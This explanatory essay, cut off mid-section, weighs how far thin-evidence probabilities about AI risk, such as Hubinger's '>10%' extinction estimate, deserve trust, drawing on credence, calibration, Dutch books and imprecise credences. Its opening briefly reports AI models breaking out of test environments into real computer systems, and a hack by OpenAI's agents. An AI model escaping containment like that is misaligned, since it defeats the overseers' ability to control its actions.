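# When thin-evidence estimates of AI risk and capability deserve weight

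## What a thin-evidence estimate is, and what can be done with one

A thin-evidence estimate is a numerical answer to a question that little data bears on. There may be few observations, no close precedent, or only an untested model linking the data to the question. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) produces many such estimates, including the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, the year a capability will arrive, and the length of the tasks a model can complete.

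The best-known recent example came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems act in line with human goals and values) at the AI company Anthropic. On the night of September 8, 2026, Hubinger wrote on the social platform X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that day and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of acting irresponsibly. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), perhaps partly because of its timing. Both companies had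 announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

The figure was not new. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, whose typical respondent gave 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. The figure was about future AI. Gaydio, a British radio station, quoted Hubinger as writing that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about AI building smarter versions of itself. He did not explain how such systems would kill everyone, as the BBC pointed out in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

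Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower bound on a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. It is not a frequency, because there are no past cases to count, and Hubinger's post contained no calculation. Taken literally, ">10%" fits a credence of 0.11 and a credence of 0.9 equally well, though a listener would normally assume something not far above 0.1.

Hubinger's estimate is also unconditional. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than" in the headline and added a proviso in the opening sentence, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger's post does not contain. The proviso makes the estimate conditional. Suppose someone thinks extinction is 30% likely without good safeguards and 2% likely with them, and gives even odds on whether good safeguards will exist. Their overall credence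 is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16. Two people could agree on the technical danger and still report very different totals because they disagree about whether governments will act.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects and sees little value in extinction estimates, credited Hubinger with naming a clear event, "kill all humans", in a debate where people use "existential risk" to mean very different things. Such estimates are usually called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, then lists some published figures. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10% to 25%. Such figures differ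 partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the idea of a numerical degree of belief, or credence, much of its modern form in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He set aside the interpretation of probability as frequency and developed a logic of partial belief, in which the strength of a belief shows in how a person would act on it. For example, someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim regards 10 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.

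Coherence requires that a person's credences in an event and in its negation add up to 1. Someone who would pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, would spend $1.05 on a pair that pays exactly $1, a certain loss. But credences of 0.1 in extinction and 0.9 in survival meet this requirement, and so do credences of 0.001 and 0.999, so coherence alone gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

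Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them should occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts rather than of any single one, so assessing it requires a record. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know fairly little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

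The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, takes in both qualities. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose ten events are in question and one of them happens. A forecaster who gave each event 10% scores

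(9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) / 10 = (0.09 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09.

A forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25, and one who said 1% every time would score about 0.098. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. If a person's real credence is *p* and the person reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

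In the example, the forecaster who said 1% was wrong by a factor of ten about how often these events happen, but the penalty after ten questions is only 0.008. It takes many resolved questions to tell good forecasts of rare events from bad ones.

Forecasts of human extinction have a worse problem than a shortage of questions, because nobody would be alive to score them if extinction happened. If humanity survives the decade, a forecast of exactly 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 0.1% gets a better score, 0.000001. The 0.1% forecast would score worse only if humanity went extinct. The lowest estimate therefore does best whenever anyone can check the scores, whether or not it was the most reasonable estimate beforehand.

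In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which was to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. Tetlock is now part of a project that has AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting from a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Losses of that size would be observable, so those forecasts can be scored. Applying the results to forecasts of eight billion deaths assumes that skill at predicting the smaller disasters carries over, and nobody can test that assumption directly.

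### Three sources of thinness

Evidence can be thin because there are few observations. Suppose a new aircraft type has made 30 flights without an accident. If the flights are independent and alike, an accident rate of nearly one in ten would still produce 30 accident-free flights about one time in twenty, so the record doesn't rule out a very dangerous aircraft. Everybody agrees that more flights would help, and standard statistical methods can measure how much doubt remains in the meantime.

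A missing reference class is a harder problem. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question that their frequency can serve as a starting point, as the safety record of earlier airliners can for a new one. For extinction through AI, several candidate classes point in opposite directions. No powerful new technology has caused human extinction, but the record is much worse for cases in which a more capable species arrived in the territory of a less capable one. Counting more cases within either class would not settle which one AI belongs to.

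The third source is an untested model, which can leave an estimate thin even where data is plentiful. There is ample data on AI progress in 2026, but people dispute what follows from it. As Lambert reconstructs the argument for recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of its own successors), progress is fast, it already depends heavily on AI tools, and those tools are superhuman in some fields, so AI will increasingly work on itself until it is superhuman in every field that matters. Lambert accepts much of the starting point but thinks the inference leaves out human bottlenecks and the uneven abilities of current models. He expects real gains that fall well short of an explosion. A commenter on Interconnects replied that a recent hack by OpenAI's agents already showed substantial risks of losing control, even without self-improvement. They are all interpreting much the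 same events with different models, and no one has yet been able to check any of these models against the disputed outcome.

Hubinger's estimate is thin in all three respects. Many AI estimates are thin in only one or two, and it matters which, because a statistical error bar normally covers only the shortage of observations. A forecast that extends a trend line can have a narrow, correctly computed interval and still be badly off because the trend was the wrong thing to extend.

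### The balance and the weight of evidence

If a coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, most people would put the probability of heads on the next toss at 50%. Most would also say 50% for a coin that has never been tossed and that may or may not be fair, even though they know much less about it than about the first coin.

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a probability from the weight of the evidence behind it in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). For Keynes, a probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. The weight is the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. New evidence may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Keynes took probability to be an objective relation between evidence and conclusion, and Ramsey disagreed, but the distinction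 is useful on either view.

The more weight an estimate has, the less new evidence moves it. Suppose each coin is tossed ten more times and lands heads every time. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible bias as equally likely at the start, gives the probability of another head as (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). That is 511/1,012, or 50.5%, for the first coin and 11/12, or 92%, for the second. Both estimates started at 50%, but ten heads moved the first by half a percentage point and the second by 42.

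How much this should matter is unclear, and Keynes said he was unsure "how much importance to attach to it". Under standard decision theory, the coins are interchangeable for a single bet that has to be placed now. They differ when the bettor can wait, because a few trial tosses of the second coin may reveal a bias worth exploiting, while the bettor would learn almost nothing from a few more tosses of the first.

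A bare "10%" gives the balance of the evidence but not its weight. According to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside may hear something closer to a measured failure rate. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has indicated both balance and weight, giving 10% to 20% and adding, in a remark that Scribner quoted, that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Extinction is also harder to estimate than the result of an untossed coin, because the symmetry between the coin's two sides suggests starting at 50%, and nothing comparable suggests where to start with AI.

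### Four responses

Someone with a thin-evidence estimate can report it as a single credence, such as 0.1, and accept that it may rest on very little. If they want to convey how much evidence supports it, they have to do so separately, in words.

The speaker can instead state a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 20%. The range may summarise the spread of opinion among several people, or reflect a speaker's doubt about where further thought would lead. In a stricter sense, it expresses an imprecise credence, a belief state represented by a set of probability functions, where no single number in the range is the person's credence. A range of dates, such as "between 2030 and 2045, with 80% probability", comes from one ordinary probability distribution and so isn't imprecise in this sense.

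To discount an estimate is to give it less influence than its face value would suggest. The formal version is shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards a prior expectation, further the noisier the estimate is. In its simplest form,

adjusted estimate = prior + *w* × (estimate − prior),

where *w* lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise rises. With a prior of 1%, an estimate of 10% and a *w* of one third, the result is 4%. Despite the name, discounting does not always lower the number. With the same prior and the same *w*, an estimate of 0.01% goes up, to 0.67%. The person who discounts is often the reader and not the speaker, so one person can state a number plainly and another can quite consistently shrink it.

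Finally, the speaker can decline to give a number. Gold (2026) urged AI researchers to do this in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, after Hubinger's post, arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Declining is different from answering "zero" or "50%", and the speaker can still discuss the danger. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote a long post about the arguments for extinction risk in which he said he was far too uncertain to press any particular position on the reader.

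People who favour different responses to thin evidence often agree about how thin it is. They disagree about four questions, most of them at least partly empirical. One is whether crude estimates have been informative in the past. If early forecasts about AI did better than chance or simple guesswork, that is a reason to give rough numbers some weight now. If they did not, that is a reason to discount such numbers heavily or leave them out. Another question is whether method helps. Structured expert elicitation, a documented procedure for drawing quantified judgments from experts and combining them, might make poor estimates usable, or might only make them look respectable.

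A published estimate can mislead readers who take it for a measurement, even if it is reasonable as a private credence. If someone refuses to give an estimate, readers may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

The last question is whether decisions need the numbers at all. Harford notes that people make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation as well as for guidance. He retells the story of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but neglected to ask what form the computing would take. Much of it went into laptops and game consoles. But it is hard to argue for a costly precaution without some arithmetic. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) used a calculation, despite his uncertainty, to argue for mathematicians working on AI safety. If they could cut the probability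 of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the risk is 1% or 30%, but it does depend on how far mathematicians could reduce it, and the evidence on that is thin as well.

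## The case for stating a single probability

People who favour stating a single probability think that anyone who has considered a question leans towards some answer, and that a number is the clearest way to say how strongly. They don't claim to know more about the future than their critics do. When the evidence is thin, they still give a number but expect to revise it.

### Bets that guarantee a loss

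The oldest argument for this view concerns consistency. Suppose Anna assigns a probability of 0.2 to robots being able to do a plumber's job by the end of 2030, and 0.3 to their first managing it between 2031 and 2035. Asked separately how likely they are to manage it by the end of 2035, she says 0.4. The rules of probability require 0.5, because the two periods don't overlap and together cover the whole time.

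If Anna treats her credences as fair prices, a bookmaker can exploit the inconsistency between them. He sells her a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if the robots arrive by 2030, and another for 30 cents that pays $1 if they arrive between 2031 and 2035. He then pays her 40 cents for a ticket that pays him $1 if they arrive by 2035. Anna has paid 50 cents and received 40, and she loses the 10-cent difference whether or not the robots arrive, because the payouts cancel.

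| When the robots arrive | Anna collects | Anna pays out | Her overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | $1 | $1 | −10 cents |
| 2031 to 2035 | $1 | $1 | −10 cents |
| Later or never | $0 | $0 | −10 cents |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it, whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a bookmaker can construct one against any set of betting prices that breaks the rules of probability. In 1955, two mathematicians independently proved the converse, that no Dutch book can be made against prices that obey the rules.

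Anna could refuse to bet, or she could meet a foolish bookmaker who takes the losing side. A bet on human extinction could never pay out. Many philosophers therefore treat the sure loss as a symptom of a deeper fault, that Anna values the same thing at 50 cents as two tickets and 40 cents as one. Ramsey wrote that such a person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he thought absurd. This version of the argument applies to extinction as well as to plumbing, although it still assumes that credences guide how a person values options.

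The argument is little help when evidence is thin, because all consistent sets of credences are equally coherent. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey called consistency the "lesser logic" and separated it from the larger logic of discovery, which concerns what the evidence supports. The argument also doesn't prove that Anna must have a credence about every question, and it assumes that she would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. Someone who would pay at most 5 cents for a ticket and sell one for no less than 20 has no single price to exploit, though the philosopher Adam Elga has argued that such a person will sometimes turn down a guaranteed profit.

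### What choices reveal

Another argument is that people who decline to give a number act on one anyway. Ramsey imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road but could cross the fields to ask someone. Suppose the wrong road would delay him by an hour, and the stranger is sure to know the way. If *p* is the traveller's credence that his road is right, asking is worth a detour of up to 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes. A traveller who would accept a six-minute detour, but no longer, is acting as though *p* were 0.9, even if he has never thought of a number.

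Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) apply similar reasoning to foreign policy in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They call it "logically impossible" to support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs. In their view, analysts have to assess probabilities and can choose only how well they do it.

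But a single decision usually shows only that someone's probability is above or below some threshold. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion. Someone who compares expected costs and benefits will support it if they think the loss is more than 2% likely, so they could believe the probability is 3% or 60%. We learn more from the traveller because we can find the longest detour he would accept, but real policies rarely offer such a range of options.

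Gowers, for example, agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. He said he was less worried than Tsimerman and didn't know how worried he ought to be, but that the stakes were high enough for many people to think seriously about the question. An observer can infer that he doesn't regard the risk as negligible, but can infer little else. The argument from action therefore works well against someone who supports or opposes a costly policy while denying any view about the odds, but it doesn't show that the person has a precise figure in mind.

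### Accountability and the value of precision

Before President Kennedy authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, his Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but their written advice said it had "a fair chance of success". According to Friedman and colleagues, the general who wrote the phrase expected readers to take it as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

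Vague phrases also make it hard to judge a forecaster afterwards. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, counts this among several predictions that AI progress has overtaken. But nobody can calculate a Brier score for it, because "doubt" could mean a credence of 0.4 or 0.01, and the remark includes neither a measure of improvement nor a date. A forecaster who gives a probability for a clear event with a deadline has much less room to explain away a failure.

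The numbers might still contain no more information than the phrases. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions asked between 2011 and 2015. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The agency chose the questions for their relevance to policy, without trying to pick ones that suited statistical models.

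All the forecasters gave numerical probabilities. The researchers computed Brier scores for the original numbers, then rounded each number to the midpoint of its verbal category and computed the scores again. Phrases such as "we judge" divide the scale into two categories, likely and unlikely. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence divide it into three, and the official vocabulary that US intelligence adopted in 2015 divides it into seven. The table gives the average percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score. Superforecasters here are the top 2% of performers in each year.

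| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven official phrases | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores on easy questions were already close to zero. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 25%, the midpoint of the "unlikely" half, raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. The median loss for superforecasters with two categories was smaller but still large, at 142%.

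These results are strong evidence against very coarse language. They give an ordinary forecaster much less reason to avoid well-defined phrases, since using seven of them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many categories a forecaster could use before finer distinctions stopped bringing a detectable gain. The average superforecaster could use about 11, or steps of roughly nine percentage points. The researchers chose conservative tests, so the true number may be higher, but the finding is better support for distinguishing 10% from 20% than for distinguishing 10% from 11%.

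The comparison leaves out what happens when people read the forecasts. Rounding to a midpoint assumes that everyone knows which range a phrase covers, and Kennedy's misreading shows that they may not. The study also did not test whether readers trust numbers too much. In a 2017 draft of the article, Friedman, Baker and colleagues conceded that better accuracy "will not always improve decision quality". They still defended precision, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which decisions will depend on the difference between 70% and 80%.

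It is doubtful how far these findings apply to extinction risk. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that the data can't show whether precision helps over several years. The benefit held for both shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but every question had to resolve before the study ended. Forecasters also can't practice predicting extinction and get feedback. In the tournament, those who answered more questions tended to make finer distinctions reliably, though the researchers could not tell how much of this came from practice and how much from having more data on those people.

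The results for low probabilities are more mixed than the overall averages suggest. For forecasts between 0% and 14%, rounding to one of seven equal categories worsened the superforecasters' scores by 86% on average. For all forecasters together, the average loss was 3.4%, and at the median rounding slightly improved accuracy. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reported Friedman's comment that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The superforecasters' results fit that comment, but these forecasters had already shown their skill on other questions, and nobody can show skill at forecasting extinction in the same way.

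Friedman and colleagues argue that their findings should encourage people in other fields, because world politics is a hard case, with unique situations and no generally accepted models. This fairly answers the claim that intuitive judgments about complicated events can never support more than a few verbal categories. It doesn't establish that judgments about the long-term effects of AI contain similar information, or show how well tournament forecasters have done on AI questions.

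### Events without precedent

Some critics object to assigning a probability to an event that can happen only once. On a frequentist view, probability describes how often something happens in repeatable trials, such as drawing balls from an urn. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it looks repeatable depends on the reference class. For example, no election or day's weather exactly repeats an earlier one.

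Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in his 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He starts with ordinary speech, where everyone accepts that an expert may say humanity "probably won't" land on Mars before 2050. Reaching Pluto and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then are both very unlikely, but Andromeda is far less likely than Pluto. A speaker could invent and explain more and more phrases to mark such differences, or simply use percentages.

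Alexander doesn't think the percentage has to convey how much evidence lies behind it. He would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, and "no" if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, even though dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and nobody has ever proposed the monkey blood idea. Listeners who want to know the difference can ask. He therefore accepts something like Keynes's distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight, but leaves the weight to a separate explanation.

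Alexander's central example is Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. He imagines them giving a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Their forecasts are well calibrated, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and they revise the number sensibly when news comes in. An oil trader would do better using their number than a random one. Alexander sees no reason to deny that 17% is the probability of impeachment, and he offers the word "shmrobability" to anyone who still objects on metaphysical grounds.

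This argument answers people who think one-off events can't have probabilities. It is less effective against someone who doubts a particular estimate, because Samotsvety's 17% is supported by a record on similar questions and by agreement among skilled forecasters, while extinction estimates have no comparable record and the people who make them disagree widely.

Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about impeachment. But he argues that someone with no knowledge should say 50%, so people who find 50% absurd must know something relevant. They know, for example, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Once they have weighed what they know, they might as well state the probability they reached.

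The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* strongly rejected the 50% rule, and the rule has a serious problem. Someone who doesn't know whether AI will destroy the world mainly through war, mainly through disease or mainly in some other way can't assign 50% to each. The three possibilities exclude one another, so the credences would add up to 150%, and a bookmaker could exploit them as he exploited Anna's. Alexander's broader case still holds, since everyone knows something about AI, but the problem makes it harder to say where an estimate should start.

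Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, focuses more on how estimates change. Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, was replying to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider AI extinction probabilities too unreliable to inform policy. Hickman argues that calling a risk "negligible" is also a claim about its likelihood, but a less clear one than a probability. Many of the most important risks, including nuclear escalation, also lack an obvious reference class, and people still have to think about what would make them more or less likely.

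Hickman's main example is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% on December 15, 2021, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. Over the same weeks, one magazine wrote that Moscow "probably won't move on Ukraine", President Biden spoke of a "distinct possibility", and a news site ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". A reader could have followed the rising risk from the numbers but would have struggled to combine the phrases. This is a single success chosen afterwards, so it shows how forecasts can help but not how often they do.

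Numbers also make mistakes easier to catch, as another of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows. A sceptic gives AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of enabling a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the chance of extinction, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman calls the revision tenfold, so the intended revised estimate was probably one in 100,000, which would be consistent. If the sceptic had only gone from "not worried" to "somewhat worried", nobody could have spotted the problem.

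Hickman concedes that the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less to policymakers than the warning signs that might come before a catastrophe. Forecasts of those signs can be checked within a few years. Hickman also suggests paying more attention to people who have predicted AI progress well. This is sensible but limited, because someone could forecast AI capabilities accurately and still be wrong about whether AI systems will turn against people.

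### Whether the numbers only report a mood

Gold dismissed figures like Hubinger's as quantified "vibes", and Harford asked, tongue in cheek, "why not just make up a number and call it P(doom)?" Alexander answers that a probability is the conclusion of reasoning that may be careful or careless. Someone who quickly says "maybe 1%" is claiming no more than someone who says "I don't know, seems unlikely". People who cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe are pointing to a conclusion he has defended at length elsewhere, where readers can find his reasons.

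Changing the question can also help distinguish a considered credence from a mood. Someone who gives 10% for extinction within a decade should give at least as much for extinction within a century, and for a disaster that kills at least a billion people within the same decade. Another test is to ask what evidence would change the estimate, and by how much. Someone who says 10% to every version of the question and can't name anything that would change it is probably reporting a mood. Passing these tests doesn't make an estimate accurate, but it does show some connection between the number and the person's other beliefs.

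A listener who sees only the number can't run such tests. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, compares the situation to a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere, because people expect an expert's probability to come from an established method, as it does in weather forecasts and surgery statistics. Valentine suggests that a researcher could say that there are no good models, that colleagues disagree about basic assumptions, and that they would answer 20% if forced. This gives the number and admits how little supports it, though Valentine warns that people usually leave out the explanation when they quote the number.

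## The case for stating a range

A range puts part of that explanation in the estimate itself. Someone who says "between 1% and 20%" conveys that the evidence is too poor to settle on one figure, and a journalist who quotes the range passes that on, however readers interpret it. Many philosophers go further and argue that a range can be the right thing to believe as well as a useful thing to say.

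### Credal sets

A credal set is the set of probability functions that represents an imprecise credence. A claim's lower probability is the lowest value that any function in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the highest.

Suppose Ben thinks that extinction from AI is 2% likely if good safeguards exist and 30% likely if they don't. He can say only that the probability of good safeguards is between 20% and 90%. One function in his credal set assigns good safeguards 20%, so it assigns extinction 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 24.4%. Another assigns good safeguards 90%, so it assigns extinction 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 4.8%. Other functions cover the values in between. Ben's lower probability of extinction is therefore 4.8% and his upper probability is 24.4%.

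Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, compares a credal set to a committee that decides by unanimous vote. All of Ben's probability functions make extinction less likely than not, so he believes this. But they disagree about whether extinction is more likely than rolling a six with a fair die, which has a chance of about 16.7%, so he doesn't believe that extinction is more likely, less likely or equally likely.

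The two endpoints leave out some of what the set contains. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, points out that a person can have the same range for two claims and still be more confident of one, because every function in the set may rank that claim higher. For example, Ben's ranges for extinction this decade and extinction this century could overlap a great deal, even though every function assigns a higher probability to extinction this century.

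One reason for using credal sets is psychological. Carr accepts that people may be unable to distinguish credences of 0.8 and 0.8000000000000001, and the finding that the average superforecaster could use only about 11 categories suggests that the real limit is much coarser. The other reason concerns the evidence and would apply even to a perfect reasoner.

### Unspecific evidence

The best-known example comes from an opponent of ranges. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who walks up to you in the street and pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on bags like this one, and the case has no symmetry like that between the two sides of a coin. Answers of 18%, 54% and 91% all seem unjustified, and a faster computer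 wouldn't help, because the problem lies in the evidence.

The philosophers James Joyce and Isaac Levi both defended imprecise credences. Joyce concluded that they "are the proper response to unspecific evidence", and Levi argued that on some evidence "making a numerically determinate judgment would be unwarranted and arbitrary". Both were writing about evidence in general, but extinction through AI seems a good candidate for an imprecise credence, since the available reference classes support opposite conclusions and we have no clear basis for weighing them.

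Joyce also argued that a precise credence commits a person to far more than it seems to. If every possible bias of an unfamiliar coin is equally likely, as Laplace assumed, the probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is 17/101, or about 16.8%, slightly higher than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. On that assumption, a person who knows nothing about the coin would be making a mistake if they preferred to bet $100 on the die. In a passage that Carr quotes, Joyce asks whether anyone really thinks their evidence supports such a specific conclusion.

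Chandler describes a related problem in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Someone who has no idea about the value of a quantity should presumably have no idea about its inverse either, but spreading credence evenly over one spreads it unevenly over the other. Suppose all you know about some AI capability is that it doubles every 3 to 12 months. Spreading your credence evenly over the doubling time gives a one-third chance that it is under six months. The same limits correspond to one to four doublings a year, and a doubling time under six months means more than two doublings a year. Spreading your credence evenly over that scale gives a two-thirds chance. A credal set can include both credence functions, so someone who uses one doesn't have to choose a scale arbitrarily.

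Philosophers who accept imprecise credences disagree about how often to use them. According to Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities*, Joyce holds that a credence should be no sharper than the evidence requires, so a precise credence can be irrational. Others merely permit ranges, and would let one person answer 35% and another "10% to 40%" to the same question.

A range can distinguish a coin with a long record of tosses from one that nobody has tossed, while a credence of 50% for each can't. But Carr notes that some philosophers also recommend ranges when the evidence is plentiful but conflicting, as in a trial with a strong prosecution and a strong defence. A reader who sees "1% to 20%" therefore can't tell whether the speaker has almost no evidence or a great deal that points both ways.

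### Choosing with a range

Someone with a single credence can choose the option with the highest expected value. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected values, and the ranges may overlap. Suppose the risk of an AI disaster is between 0.1% and 10%, the disaster would cause a loss of 100, and a measure costing 1 would remove the risk. The expected loss from doing nothing is between 0.1 and 10, so it may be less or more than the cost of the measure.

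Chandler sets out several rules for such cases. Maximin expected utility rates each option by its lowest expected value under any function in the set, and chooses the option with the highest rating. Doing nothing gets −10 and the measure gets −1, so maximin requires the measure. E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one function. The measure is best at a risk of 5% and doing nothing is best at 0.5%, so either choice is permissible. Maximality permits an option unless some alternative is better under every function. It also permits either choice here, because neither option is better throughout the range.

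E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when a half measure is added as a third. Suppose the half measure costs 0.6 and halves the risk. The table gives the expected loss from each option, including its cost.

| Option | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Half measure | 0.65 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
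| Full measure | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The half measure is not the best option at any level of risk, so E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits it because it beats the full measure when the risk is 0.1% and beats doing nothing when the risk is 10%.

Maximin gives a definite answer, but it considers only the worst case. In this example, it would still require the measure if the price rose to 9.9, even though that would be a bad deal at nearly every value in the range. If the top of the range fell from 10% to 0.9%, maximin would reject the measure even at a price of 1. Carr also notes that the rule sometimes requires people to turn down free information.

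One argument for maximin is that it fits the way many people choose. Mahtani describes a version of Daniel Ellsberg's case in which an urn holds 50 black balls and 100 others that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered £100 for guessing the colour of a ball, people typically prefer to bet on black rather than red, but on "red or yellow" rather than "black or yellow". No single credence explains both choices for someone who maximises expected value, because the first implies that red is less than one third likely and the second implies that it is more. Maximin explains both by comparing worst cases. Black has a known chance of one third, while red might have none. "Red or yellow" has a known chance of two thirds, while "black or yellow" might have only one third. People who choose this way may be making a mistake, but it is a common and understandable one.

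### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for choosing with ranges is acceptable. Let H be some claim, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Elga offers Sally bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. She cares only about money, she knows from the start that both bets are coming, and her opinion about H stays the same.

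| Bets that Sally accepts | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |
| A only | −$10 | +$15 |
| B only | +$15 | −$10 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

If Sally had a single credence *p* in H, bet A would be worth 15 − 25*p* dollars to her and bet B would be worth 25*p* − 10. She would have reason to refuse A only if *p* were at least 0.6, and to refuse B only if *p* were at most 0.4. She would therefore never refuse both.

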